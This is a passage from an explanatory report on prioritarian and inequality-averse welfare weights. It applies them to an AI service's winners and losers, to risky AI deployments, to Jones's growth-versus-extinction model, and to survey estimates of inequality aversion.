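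The formula has some odd consequences. At γ = 1, ε is 1 whatever η is. At γ = 2, raising η from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers ε from 1.5 to 1.2, because a higher η shrinks the ratio between the two groups' well-being from 2 to about 1.3, so γ has less effect. The formula also stops working at η = 1, and the estimates that governments use are all at or above that value.

Different pairs of η and γ can produce the same ε. One analyst might believe that η is 1 and give no extra priority to anyone, while another believes that η is 0.5 and sets γ to 1. They would evaluate every change in income the same way, despite disagreeing about psychology and morality. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a separate view. Relabeling g(w) as "well-being" turns the prioritarian sum into an ordinary utilitarian one. Prioritarians answer that analysts have to settle how to measure well-being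 on independent grounds before choosing a moral ranking, and under any such measure the two views disagree.

Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that it is hard to say what this measure of well-being is. Some prioritarians treat the quantity of well-being as a basic notion that needs no definition. Others use *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*, a scale that analysts construct from people's preferences between gambles. Greaves regards these as two distinct theories and argues that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the second. That scale reflects people's caution about risk, which is different from how well their lives are going.

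If only incomes change, the dispute makes no practical difference, because ε alone fixes the weights. It matters when an analyst estimates η from insurance choices and then adds γ. Those choices may reflect both the falling value of extra money and a dislike of ending up badly off, so adding γ could count that dislike twice.

### Where well-being is zero

At η = 1, well-being is the logarithm of income plus a constant. Writing it as u = ln(y/y0) makes well-being zero at an income of y0, and the weight on a dollar becomes

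1 / (y · [ln(y/y0)]^γ).

Changing y0 shifts everyone's well-being by the same amount. This leaves all gains and losses unchanged, so utility weights stay the same. But it changes the ratios between levels of well-being, and prioritarian weights depend on those ratios through γ. Ratios between temperatures also depend on where the scale puts zero. For example, 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

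If y0 is $1,000, well-being is 3.22 for the losers of the AI service and 4.61 for the winners, a ratio of 1.43. At γ = 1, this raises the losers' relative weight from 4 to about 5.7. If y0 is $10,000, well-being is 0.92 and 2.30, the ratio is 2.51 and the relative weight is about 10. If each winner gains $300, the service fails at both values of y0. If each winner gained $800 instead, the service would pass by about $228,000 with the lower y0 and fail by about $205,000 with the higher one, even though the two analysts would agree on η, γ and everyone's income.

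The weights also no longer correspond to a single ε. With y0 at $10,000 and γ = 1, inequality aversion is about 2.1 around an income of $25,000 and 1.4 around $100,000. It rises as income falls toward the zero point, where the weight on a dollar grows without limit. Below that point, the formula doesn't give a sensible answer.

Choosing y0 therefore means deciding how badly off people must be before their claims override almost everything else. Analysts can't infer the answer from choices about saving or insurance, because people would make the same choices whatever constant the analyst added to their well-being. Choices about survival might show the income at which people would regard life as barely worth living, but whether priority should become unlimited at that income or another is still a moral question.

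One way to avoid this problem is to make priority depend on differences in well-being instead of ratios. The *Kolm–Pollak function* does this by adding up −e^(−ku) across people, where u is a person's well-being and k sets the strength of priority. Adding a constant to everyone's well-being then multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. If well-being is the logarithm of income, this function gives a constant ε of 1 + k. But k now depends on the unit of well-being, so an analyst who doubles everyone's well-being numbers has to halve k to keep the same ranking.

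### Weights an analyst can use

Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2025), in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, turn η and γ into weights that analysts can calculate from public data. They treat well-being over a lifetime as the number of healthy years a person lives multiplied by how much well-being their income provides each year. In this report's symbols (they write ε for η), the weight of a person with income y and healthy life expectancy Q is

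w = (y/m)^(−η) × [(Q/Qm) × (u(y)/u(m))]^(−γ),

where u(y) = (y^(1−η) − y0^(1−η)) / (1−η), m is the median income and Qm is the healthy life expectancy of a typical person. The first factor is the utility weight. The second gives extra priority to people who can expect poorer or shorter lives.

They suggest 1.5 for η and use both 1 and 2 for γ. They regard γ as an ethical choice that analysts shouldn't make for policymakers, though surveys of people's moral preferences can help identify a reasonable range. For y0, they want an income so low that people would be indifferent between survival and death. Almost 700 million people live on less than $2.15 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, so they set y0 lower, at $1 a day. Setting it at the $1,000 a year used above would give all of these people negative welfare.

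The next table gives the relative weight on the losers' dollars in the running example under different assumptions, supposing both groups have the same healthy life expectancy.

| η | Income at which well-being is zero | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 4 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 1 | $10,000 | 4 | 10.1 | 25.3 |
| 1.5 | $365 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | $10,000 | 8 | 14.9 | 27.7 |

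With the values that Ferranna and colleagues suggest, in the fourth row, γ hardly matters. Someone on $25,000 is so far above the zero point of a dollar a day that their well-being is only about 6 per cent lower than that of someone on $100,000. This low zero point is the main reason the results for γ = 0 and γ = 2 differ so little, so the small difference does not show that extra priority is unimportant.

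Length of life can matter more than income here. If the winners could expect 70 healthy years and the losers 60, the relative weight would rise from 8.5 to about 10 at γ = 1, and from 9.1 to about 12.4 at γ = 2. Ferranna and colleagues assume a ten-year gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest fifths of the population in rich countries.

The paper tests the method on four invented policies in a low-income country of 30 million people. Each policy costs $100 million and prevents 300 deaths among the young. The policies differ in whether the lives saved are spread evenly or mostly among the poor, and in whether everyone pays the same amount or pays in proportion to income. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ranks an even spread of lives saved higher, because richer people would pay more for safety, and its ranking doesn't depend on who bears the cost. Every weighted version ranks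 highest the policy that mainly saves the poor and charges people in proportion to income. Utility weights alone produce this result, so the example supports weighting in general more than it supports a positive γ.

Parfit noted that priority for the worse off could depend on how people fare now or over their whole lives. A graduate student on $25,000, for example, may be poor this year but well off over a lifetime. The method uses whole lifetimes, but it is less well suited to such cases because it assumes that people keep the same income throughout their lives. It would treat the student like someone who earns $25,000 until retirement. Ferranna and colleagues also provide separate weights for expected and actual lifetimes, since prioritarians disagree about how to treat people whose prospects are uncertain.

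### Two proposals from 2026

So far γ has been a fixed number. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, let the strength of priority vary with how well society is doing. They start from medical triage, where hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients. In an emergency, many hospitals switch to saving as many lives as possible, as New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators recommend.

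A simple switch between the two rules can contradict itself. Suppose society is in crisis whenever overall welfare is below some threshold. Following the crisis rule may save enough lives to push welfare above the threshold, where the normal rule applies. Following the normal rule may then push welfare back below it. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to match the level that results from it. In the simplest version, welfare v solves

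v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest,

where "average" and "lowest" refer to patients' chances of survival. The worst-off patients get more weight as v rises.

In the illustration, a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 10 to 20 per cent for weak patients and from 50 to 100 per cent for strong patients. The table shows the equation's results for a hospital with enough ventilators for half of its patients.

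| Weak patients | Who gets ventilators first | Average survival | Lowest survival | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Weak | 67% | 20% | 0.456 |
| 10% | Strong | 71% | 10% | 0.441 |
| 30% | Weak | 51% | 20% | 0.389 |
| 30% | Strong | 63% | 10% | 0.412 |

The hospital should treat weak patients first unless they make up more than about 19 per cent of patients, in which case it should treat strong patients first.

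This reasoning is harder to apply to income. It would give the poor less extra priority in a recession, when losing $100 may be especially hard to bear. Echenique and colleagues also describe the reverse pattern, in which priority for the worst off rises in bad times, and connect it to governments that directed education spending towards vulnerable students during crises. The logarithmic formula with a zero point already follows this reverse pattern. If y0 stays at $10,000 and everyone's income doubles, the relative weight on the losers in the running example drops from about 10 to 7.4 at γ = 1. Whether priority rises or falls with overall welfare, the dependence has a practical drawback, because people whom the AI service doesn't affect can again change the verdict on it.

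Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, give priority to people whose background left them with worse prospects. They divide the population into groups according to circumstances that people can't control, such as their parents' income, and calculate the average logarithm of income in each group, U. Social welfare is then

−(1/θ) × ln(Σ q·e^(−θU)),

where q is a group's share of the population and θ measures aversion to unequal opportunity. Their assumptions imply logarithmic utility, which fixes η at 1. That is lower than most of the estimates of η from people's behaviour. Because the function is exponential, it doesn't need a zero point.

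Under this function, the weight on a dollar depends on both a person's income and the prospects of the group they come from. Suppose the typical (geometric mean) income is $40,000 among people with poor parents and $80,000 among people with rich parents. At θ = 1, if two people have the same income, a dollar to the one with poor parents gets twice the weight. If the people who lose from the AI service all had poor parents and the winners all had rich ones, the losers' relative weight would be 8 instead of 4. If the backgrounds were reversed, it would be 2, and the service would pass.

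Some readers will find this last result attractive, because it favours people who have overcome a disadvantage. Others will object that a person on $25,000 needs the money just as much whoever their parents were. The method also requires data on the family backgrounds of winners and losers, which an ordinary appraisal doesn't collect.

Wienand and colleagues apply it to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s. Children's incomes depended much more on their parents' incomes among those born in the 1960s than among those born in the 1950s, but social welfare didn't fall correspondingly at low, plausible values of θ. Rankings of cohorts and regions rarely held at every value of θ they considered, even within a narrow range.

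## When nobody knows in advance who will lose

In the running example, anyone can identify the 1,000 losers before the AI service starts. In other deployments, developers can often predict only how many people will lose. For example, a developer may expect a medical AI system to harm about one user in a hundred without knowing which users. A prioritarian then has to choose between giving priority to people with poor prospects and giving it to people whose lives turn out badly.

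*Ex ante* prioritarianism looks at prospects. It averages each person's well-being over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and then applies the flattening function g to that average. *Ex post* prioritarianism applies g to each person's well-being in each possible outcome and averages afterwards. With u for well-being and E for the probability-weighted average, the two scores are

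ex ante: Σ g(E[u]), and ex post: E[Σ g(u)].

Adler and Norheim use the ex post score when they extend prioritarianism to uncertain policies.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a lifetime well-being of 50, on a scale where 0 is a life no better than never existing and 100 is an uncommonly good life. An AI deployment would raise 990 of them to 51 and lower the other 10 people to 5. In one version, everyone knows who the 10 are, perhaps because they share a rare condition that the system handles badly. In the other, the 10 will be chosen at random, so each person faces a 1 per cent risk. The table shows how the deployment changes each score when γ = 1, which makes g the logarithm.

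| Rule | 10 known people | 10 people picked by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | +540 | +540 |
| Ex ante priority | −3.4 | +10.7 |
| Ex post priority | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Suppose a deployment raises well-being from 50 to 51 for 990 people and lowers it from 50 to 5 for 10 others. If the victims are known in advance, the ex ante and ex post prioritarian rules agree. At γ = 1, the deployment fails both, because the losses are worth 10 × ln(50/5) = 23.0 and the gains only 990 × ln(51/50) = 19.6. If chance picks the victims, everyone's expected well-being rises from 50 to 50.54, so the deployment passes the ex ante rule at every γ. The ex post result is the same as when the victims are known, because 10 people still end up at 5. The deployment fails that rule at any γ above about 0.86.

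The ex ante verdict depends on how much the evaluator knows. If a test revealed the names of the 10 losers just before launch, the score would fall from +10.7 to −3.4, even though everyone already knew there would be 10 losers. A developer could therefore keep the favorable verdict by not running the test.

### A risk to one person

The ex post rule has its own problem when only one person is at risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, use such a case to object to prioritarianism, and Porter (2012) sets it out in detail in *In Defence of the Priority View*. A woman has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far she could walk. She must choose a treatment in advance. One would make the very severe impairment merely severe, and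 the other would cure the slight one. She is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger deciding for her could reasonably be indifferent too, but with any positive γ the rule requires the stranger to choose the treatment for the very severe impairment. It can require this even when she prefers the other treatment.

*Equality versus Priority*, by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, gives a version with numbers. Cathy, a healthy teenager, has an even chance of becoming disabled. If her family moves to the city, her well-being will be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she becomes disabled. In the suburb, it will be 70 or 30. Her expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so someone who cared only about Cathy would choose the suburb. The ex post rule ranks the city higher at any γ above about 0.17. If her parents followed the rule, they would be acting against her expected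 interests even though nobody else's interests are at stake.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also object that the rule treats a trade-off within one life like a trade-off between two people. They imagine two children, Denise and Edmund, who would each have a well-being of 60 in the city. The suburb has an even chance of raising one child's well-being and an even chance of lowering one child's by 10. At γ = 1, the ex post rule accepts the suburb if the possible gain is more than 12. This threshold is the same whether Denise faces both the possible gain and the possible loss or Edmund faces the loss instead. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it should be higher when Edmund faces the loss, because he would bear a risk for a benefit that only Denise could receive.

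Porter denies that the judgement about one person is obvious. The treatment for the very severe impairment could save the woman from a life spent mostly in bed, and many people would think that more important than helping her walk further, whatever she preferred. He also finds no independent argument for a higher threshold when two people are involved. A prioritarian can say that a loss to someone badly off matters equally in both cases.

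Parfit compares two cases. In the first, Tom has an even chance of being very badly off, at a welfare level of 10, or very well off, at 80. We can either raise him to 20 if he is badly off or raise him to 91 if he is well off. In the second, Tom and Ted both face these odds, but exactly one of them will be badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help the badly off person in the second case, but would not necessarily choose the benefit Tom gets if he is badly off in the first. Parfit replies that Tom's prospects are identical in both cases, so if Tom could complain about being passed over in one, he could also complain in the other.

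Otsuka and Voorhoeve can answer that in the second case Tom would lose out to Ted, while in the first he would only be worse off than he himself could have been with better luck. That difference seems real, though it's less clear that it should decide what we do.

### Gambles that everyone would accept

With more than one person, the ex post rule can reject a gamble that every affected person would accept. Helping whichever of Tom and Ted is well off gives each of them an expected well-being of 50.5, compared with 50 if we help whichever is badly off. The ex post rule still requires us to help the one who is badly off. In the example with 1,000 people, it rejects a deployment that all of them could want for themselves.

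Parfit accepts this result. He distinguishes an act that is worse for everyone in expectation from one that is actually worse for everyone. Blocking the deployment is worse for all 1,000 in expectation but is certain to spare 10 of them a very bad life. This defence is weaker in Cathy's case, where moving to the city might help nobody.

*In defense of priority and equality* (Segall, 2015) argues that prioritarians can withstand Otsuka and Voorhoeve's criticism only by giving up the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If prioritarians may recommend something that is better for no one, they can't consistently condemn egalitarians for doing the same. Parfit's distinction partly answers this, since levelling down leaves nobody actually better off, while the ex post rule at least gives someone a chance of a real benefit.

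Parfit also proposes a hybrid that gives priority both to people with poor prospects and to people who end up badly off. He leaves open how to balance the two. The hybrid makes it easier to justify a risk that Denise alone bears than one imposed on Edmund for her benefit. But under the hybrid, the city can still be the right choice for Cathy, and it makes no difference whether people share the same fate.

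Suppose instead that the deployment has a 99 per cent chance of raising all 1,000 people to 51 and a 1 per cent chance of dropping them all to 5. The ex ante score is still +10.7 and the ex post score is still −3.4, so any given mixture of the two scores this version the same as the one in which chance picks 10 victims. The difference might matter, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the shared risk is easier to justify, since nobody gains at anyone else's expense and no inequality results.

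For each possible outcome, their egalitarian alternative finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. If we use the logarithm, the outcome with 10 victims is as good as everyone having 49.83, which is worse than the present 50. The shared gamble is worth 50.54, so it passes. By this method, the suburb is also the better choice for Cathy. To separate Denise's case from Edmund's, Otsuka and Voorhoeve add a concern for inequality in people's prospects.

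This approach gives up separability, since its verdict can depend on people whom the decision doesn't affect. Parfit points out that this dependence can undo the intended result. If most other people in the world are at 50, two people who fall to 10 together are equal to each other but far below most others, so an egalitarian still has a reason to protect them.

### Risk aversion and inequality aversion

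The same curvature parameter, η, can describe dislike of risk or of inequality. Suppose someone has an even chance of earning $25,000 or $100,000 next year, and a contract would cost them $100 in the first case and pay them $300 in the second. Under the isoelastic function, they should refuse the contract if their η is above 0.79, which is also the break-even value for the AI service. The values match because averaging over two equally likely incomes is the same calculation as averaging over two groups of equal size.

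The two cases differ morally because the person who signs the contract might receive either amount, whereas the people on $25,000 have no chance of getting the winners' $300. Someone could therefore sign the contract and still object to the service. Utilitarians sometimes connect the two cases by asking what people would choose for themselves if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Parfit rejects this argument because self-interest combined with impartiality is already close to utilitarianism, so the argument assumes much of what it is meant to support.

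Mixing up the two kinds of aversion can lead a government to buy people more safety than they want. In the earlier insurance example, a person whose η is 1 would pay up to about $6,700 for full cover. An ex post prioritarian who added enough priority to bring the total curvature to 2 would be willing to charge them about $9,100. The extra $2,400 comes from applying the planner's priority for badly-off people to one person's possible futures. For the same reason, a survey that asks people to choose between gambles for themselves doesn't directly measure how much inequality they would accept between other people.

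### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) shows how much curvature can matter when inequality plays no part. He asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries an extinction risk of δ. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀·e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume c forever.

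Well-being per year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + ln c when η = 1.

Jones writes γ for this parameter, but it has the role of η here. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. Society chooses T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c). One more year of AI lowers the chance of survival by a fraction δ and raises consumption by a fraction g, so the best stopping point is where

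u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. With illustrative values of 10 per cent for g and 1 per cent for δ, the right side is 10. Society should therefore use the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption.

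Setting today's consumption to 1 and choosing ū so that the value of life starts at 6 gives:

- η = 1: 6 + ln c = 10, so c ≈ 55
- η = 2: 7c − 1 = 10, so c ≈ 1.57
- η = 3: 6.5c² − 0.5 = 10, so c ≈ 1.27

Reaching these levels takes 40, 4.5 and 2.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 33, 4 and 2 per cent respectively. A higher η makes each further increase in consumption less valuable compared with the life people would be risking, so they stop sooner. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at any of these values of η.

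In a second version, society faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little when η is 2 because well-being can't rise above ū. Today's level is 6 out of a possible 7, so someone with no other prospect of growth would accept a risk of at most one seventh, or 14 per cent, to reach the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1 per cent. The gains from longer lives aren't capped like this. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years, which can justify a much larger risk.

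None of these results depends on fairness between people. Everyone in the calculations has the same consumption, gets the same growth and faces the same risk, and the size of the population cancels out, so a single person deciding about their own life would reach the same answer. A high η makes that person cautious because extra consumption would add little to their welfare, whether or not they care about inequality.

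People disagree once their consumption differs. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. At η = 2 in the first version, someone with half the average consumption would want about 11 years of AI, with a total risk of nearly 11 per cent, while someone with twice the average would refuse to start. Deciding between them requires a view about how much each person's interests count, which η alone doesn't provide.

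Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people see the two differently and that this could justify more caution about extinction. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's egalitarian method supports less caution, because a risk that everyone shares creates no inequality.

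### Weights that leave risky choices open

Planners who agree completely on distributional weights can still disagree about shared risks. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, proves that the weights used when outcomes are certain don't determine the ranking of risky policies. He considers planners who care only about the probabilities of outcomes, never object to a group getting more, and don't change their rankings when the same unrelated risk is added to both options. Each such planner behaves like a mixture of evaluators with different weights and attitudes to risk. Choices between riskless options reveal only the average of those weights.

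Suppose two groups have equal weights. One planner adds up the groups' weighted payoffs in each outcome and then adjusts the total for risk. Another adjusts each group's payoff for risk and then adds up the results. If both planners are equally risk-averse and use Whitmeyer's exponential formula, an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth −ln(½e^(−1) + ½), or about 0.38, to either planner.

| Policy | Adds up first | Adjusts each group's risk first |
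|---|---|---|
| Each group gets ½ for certain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One group gets 1 and the other 0, at even odds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Both get 1 or both get 0, at even odds | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The two planners rank all certain outcomes identically. The first doesn't mind one group getting everything as long as the total is safe, but dislikes a risk that both groups share. This resembles the special caution about extinction that Jones describes. The second dislikes any risk to a group, whether or not the other group shares it. No consistently risk-averse planner of this kind would rank the third policy above the second, so the egalitarian preference for sharing a fate can't come from risk aversion alone.

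Whitmeyer also works out when all risk-averse planners with the same weights would agree. For two small reforms with the same weighted average payoff, they all consider the first at least as good only if its weighted total is no more variable than the second's under every set of weights, not just the agreed ones, except sets that count a group the agreed weights ignore. A government that publishes a distributional exponent, as HM Treasury does, therefore still has to say how its analysts should compare a deployment with predictable victims to one that puts everyone at risk together.

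## Measuring how much inequality people will accept

Governments usually take their distributional exponents from estimates of η, which come mostly from how people handle their own money. Another possible source is people's views on inequality. Researchers have asked thousands of people how much income or well-being they would give up for a more equal distribution, and have converted the answers into values of ε or γ. These values could show whether the break-even ε of 0.79 for the AI service in the running example is high, but they fall on both sides of it, largely because researchers ask different questions.

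### Transfers and societies

One common question, based on the economist Arthur Okun's leaky bucket, is how much money people would accept losing in a government transfer from rich to poor. The more loss they accept, the more averse they are to inequality. If the richer person has four times the poorer person's income, someone with a given ε should accept the transfer as long as at least 4^(−ε) of each dollar arrives, which is half at ε = 0.5 and a quarter at ε = 1.

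*Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007) reports a 2006 postal survey of a random sample of Finns. Of the 3,000 people sent questionnaires, 45 per cent replied. The questionnaire proposed raising taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax and spending the money on people with less than €800. In one version, respondents read that high earners might work less and that administration would cost money, so only €25 of every €100 would benefit low earners. In other versions, the figure was €50, €6 or €1.50. Each person saw one version and said whether they were still in favour.

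Blocking the AI service would work like this transfer. Each person on $100,000 would forgo a gain of $300 and each person on $25,000 would avoid a loss of $100, so a third of the money would get through. The Finnish amounts also assume a fourfold income gap. Anyone who would accept the transfer when €33 of every €100 gets through should therefore object to the service.

The same respondents also chose between two societies, presented as possible outcomes of a wage negotiation. In one, a low earner would make €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480, roughly as in Finland at the time. In the other, the three would make €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190. Pirttilä and Uusitalo varied the wages in the more unequal society to match the same four values of ε.

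| ε being tested | Low earners get, per €100 | For the transfer | Against | Prefer equal wages | Prefer unequal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 30% | 36% | 72% | 8% |
| 1 | €25 | 29% | 37% | 66% | 9% |
| 2 | €6 | 23% | 46% | 61% | 13% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 24% | 44% | 58% | 19% |

The remaining respondents couldn't say. More people opposed the transfer than supported it even when half of the money reached the recipients, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median ε below 0.5. But most people preferred equal wages in every version of the wage question, which puts the median ε above 3.

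The true gap may be even wider, because the wage options seem to test higher values of ε than their labels suggest. Someone with ε = 1 compares societies by the sum of the logarithms of incomes. For the three incomes listed above, that sum is higher in the unequal society (23.56 against 23.27), so that person should prefer it, although the question is supposed to leave them indifferent.

Other studies also find a lower ε with transfer questions than with choices between societies. Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite two experiments with students. The median ε was between 0.1 and 0.2 in an experiment by Amiel, Creedy and Hurn, which used transfer questions, and between 1 and 2 in one by Carlsson and colleagues, which asked Swedish students to choose between societies. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reviews this literature and gives typical ranges of 0.1 to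 0.5 for transfer questions and 1 to over 3 for society questions. The AI service passes at every value in the range for transfer questions but fails at every value in the range for society questions.

### Why the answers differ

Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may want fair pay for work but dislike unconditional payments to people who don't work. Of the respondents who opposed the transfer, 63 per cent still preferred the more equal wages. People who blamed the poor for their poverty were also less likely to support the transfer. This objection hardly applies to people who lose money because of the AI service, since they had been earning that money. If this explanation is right, the society questions are the better guide to what people would think of the service.

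Another explanation favours the transfer questions, which state the leak explicitly. People comparing two wage distributions have to work out for themselves how much less income the equal one provides, and some might choose differently if they saw the figure. An appraisal of the AI service would state the winners' gains as plainly as the losers' losses.

The isoelastic function could also be the wrong shape. Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite evidence that people dislike inequality among low incomes but hardly mind it among high ones. In that case no single ε would describe their views, and estimates of ε would depend on which part of the income distribution people were asked about.

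The size of the leak had surprisingly little effect on support for the transfer, which fell from 30 to 24 per cent as the amount that arrived fell from €50 to €1.50. Nearly a quarter of respondents were willing to take €100 from one person to give another €1.50, which suggests that many were saying whether they liked redistribution at all, however much money was lost. Both questions still helped predict people's views on taxes and benefits, the wage question more reliably. The survey seems better at showing who cares more about inequality than at measuring how much they care.

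The low values from transfer questions are also hard to reconcile with the evidence on η. At η = 1.3, a utilitarian would accept the Finnish transfer even if only €17 of every €100 reached the recipients, but most respondents who gave an opinion rejected it even when €50 did. Perhaps they doubted that money matters so much less to the rich, or thought that high earners were entitled to keep what they earned. Either way, a survey value of 0.3 can't be read as an estimate of η plus some moral priority.

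People's aversion to inequality also depends on what is unequal. The OECD describes an American survey by Cropper and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two policies for two regions of equal size. Under the first policy, the risk of death would be 1 in 1,000 in one region and 9 in 1,000 in the other. Under the second, it would be 7 in 1,000 in both, so more people would die in total. Excluding the roughly 30 per cent who always chose equal risks, the average respondent would accept over 20 per cent more cancer cases to equalise the risk. Including them raises the average to 50 per cent. In the same survey, people would give up only 2 to 5 per cent of average income to make incomes equal. An ε estimated from questions about income could therefore badly understate public concern about a medical AI system that works worse for some patients.

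### Rating gains in life satisfaction

Surveys about income can't separate the diminishing value of extra income from priority for the worse off. Layard and Oparina avoid this by asking about well-being directly, so the parameter they call α is γ rather than ε. They measure well-being by life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 ("not at all" satisfied) to 10 ("completely").

In August 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 UK adults for the study. Respondents rated their own lives, read how the rest of the population answers, then judged how important it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. Layard and Oparina fixed the importance of a step from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a number from 0 to 100. The table shows the median answers next to an isoelastic curve with γ = 0.48.

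| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Curve with γ = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The median respondent considered the step from 9 to 10 about half as important as the step from 2 to 3. Layard and Oparina estimate γ at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. Rounding γ to 0.5 means measuring welfare by adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction scores. The curve fits well at both ends of the scale but gives too little weight to people in the middle.

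These weights can change which policy is best. In the paper's example, one policy raises life satisfaction from 2 to 3 for 1,000 people, and another, at the same cost, raises it from 8 to 9 for 1,500 people. The second produces more life satisfaction in total, but with the median weights the first is better, with a weighted gain of 100,000 compared to 75,000.

The standard error covers only sampling error, and other choices affect the estimate more. The estimate falls to 0.39 if the regression includes the fixed step from 2 to 3, and rises to 0.62 if the regression fits the mean answer rather than the median. The estimate also depends on where the scale starts, for the same reason that prioritarian weights depend on where well-being is zero. If the scale ran from 1 to 11, the fall from 100 to 49 would imply a γ of about 0.59 instead of 0.47.

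Many people also struggled with the task, and about 21 per cent said the questions made no sense to them at all. The estimate is −0.10 for this group and 0.61 for those who said the questions made complete sense. People who had difficulty tended to give every step the same importance, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality.

### Gambles with other people's lives

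*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. The researchers asked 300 UK adults to imagine being policymakers and choose between policies. For example, if everyone in a group had a life satisfaction of 6, one policy would keep them all at 6, while another would raise many to 8 but lower others to 4. The choice would affect the respondent too, and nobody could tell in advance who would lose. If respondents refused the second policy when half would lose, the researchers offered it again with 1 loser in 5, then 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in a million.

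On each question that didn't involve death, the median respondent refused the policy with 1 loser in 5 and accepted it with 1 in 10. When Cooper and colleagues averaged each person's answers across these questions, the median respondent weighted a loss 4 times as heavily as an equal gain. On the isoelastic function, a ratio of 4 implies a γ of about 2.5 for people who start at 4 on the scale and more than 5 for people who start at 8. Layard and Oparina's γ of 0.48 would give ratios of only 1.1 to 1.3.

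Layard and Oparina also compare their own survey with the gambles by setting the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. In the survey, moving someone from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50. In the gambles, it is worth between about 2 and 12, depending on how the analyst combines people's answers.

Part of the difference may come from how people handle small probabilities. If respondents treat a 1 in a million chance as much larger than it is, they will look more averse to inequality than they are. To test this, Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. The median answers to the policymaker questions put this level at 5.69, so a typical respondent would give up nearly 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for complete equality. After a standard correction for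 small probabilities, the respondent would give up at most about 0.7 points in any version of the calculation. The correction is uncertain because nobody has measured how people treat probabilities below 1 in 100.

The answers may also reflect people's fears for themselves. Cooper and colleagues checked this by offering respondents similar gambles involving medical treatments that would affect only themselves. The median ratio fell to 2.2, and 73 per cent of people were more averse to inequality between others than to risk in their own lives. This supports treating the two attitudes separately, although they were closely related (a correlation of 0.62). But some of the extra caution people showed when choosing for others may come from not knowing what risks those others would want to take, rather than from giving priority to the worse off.

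People's aversion to inequality in these gambles was not significantly related to their politics. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction may not trigger political loyalties the way questions about money do.

### What a survey value of γ does to the verdict

The γ values of 0.48 and 2.5 can't be compared directly with the break-even ε of 0.79, because they don't include the fall in the value of extra money as people get richer. If η is 1 or more, the AI service fails for any non-negative γ the surveys find.

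If η is 0.5, whether the service passes depends on γ. The winners then have twice the losers' well-being, and the service breaks even at a γ of 0.58. With Layard and Oparina's median of 0.48, the losers' relative weight is 2.79 and the service passes by about $21,000. With their mean of 0.62, the weight is 3.07 and the service fails by about $7,000. Using the gambles instead would give a weight of more than 11.

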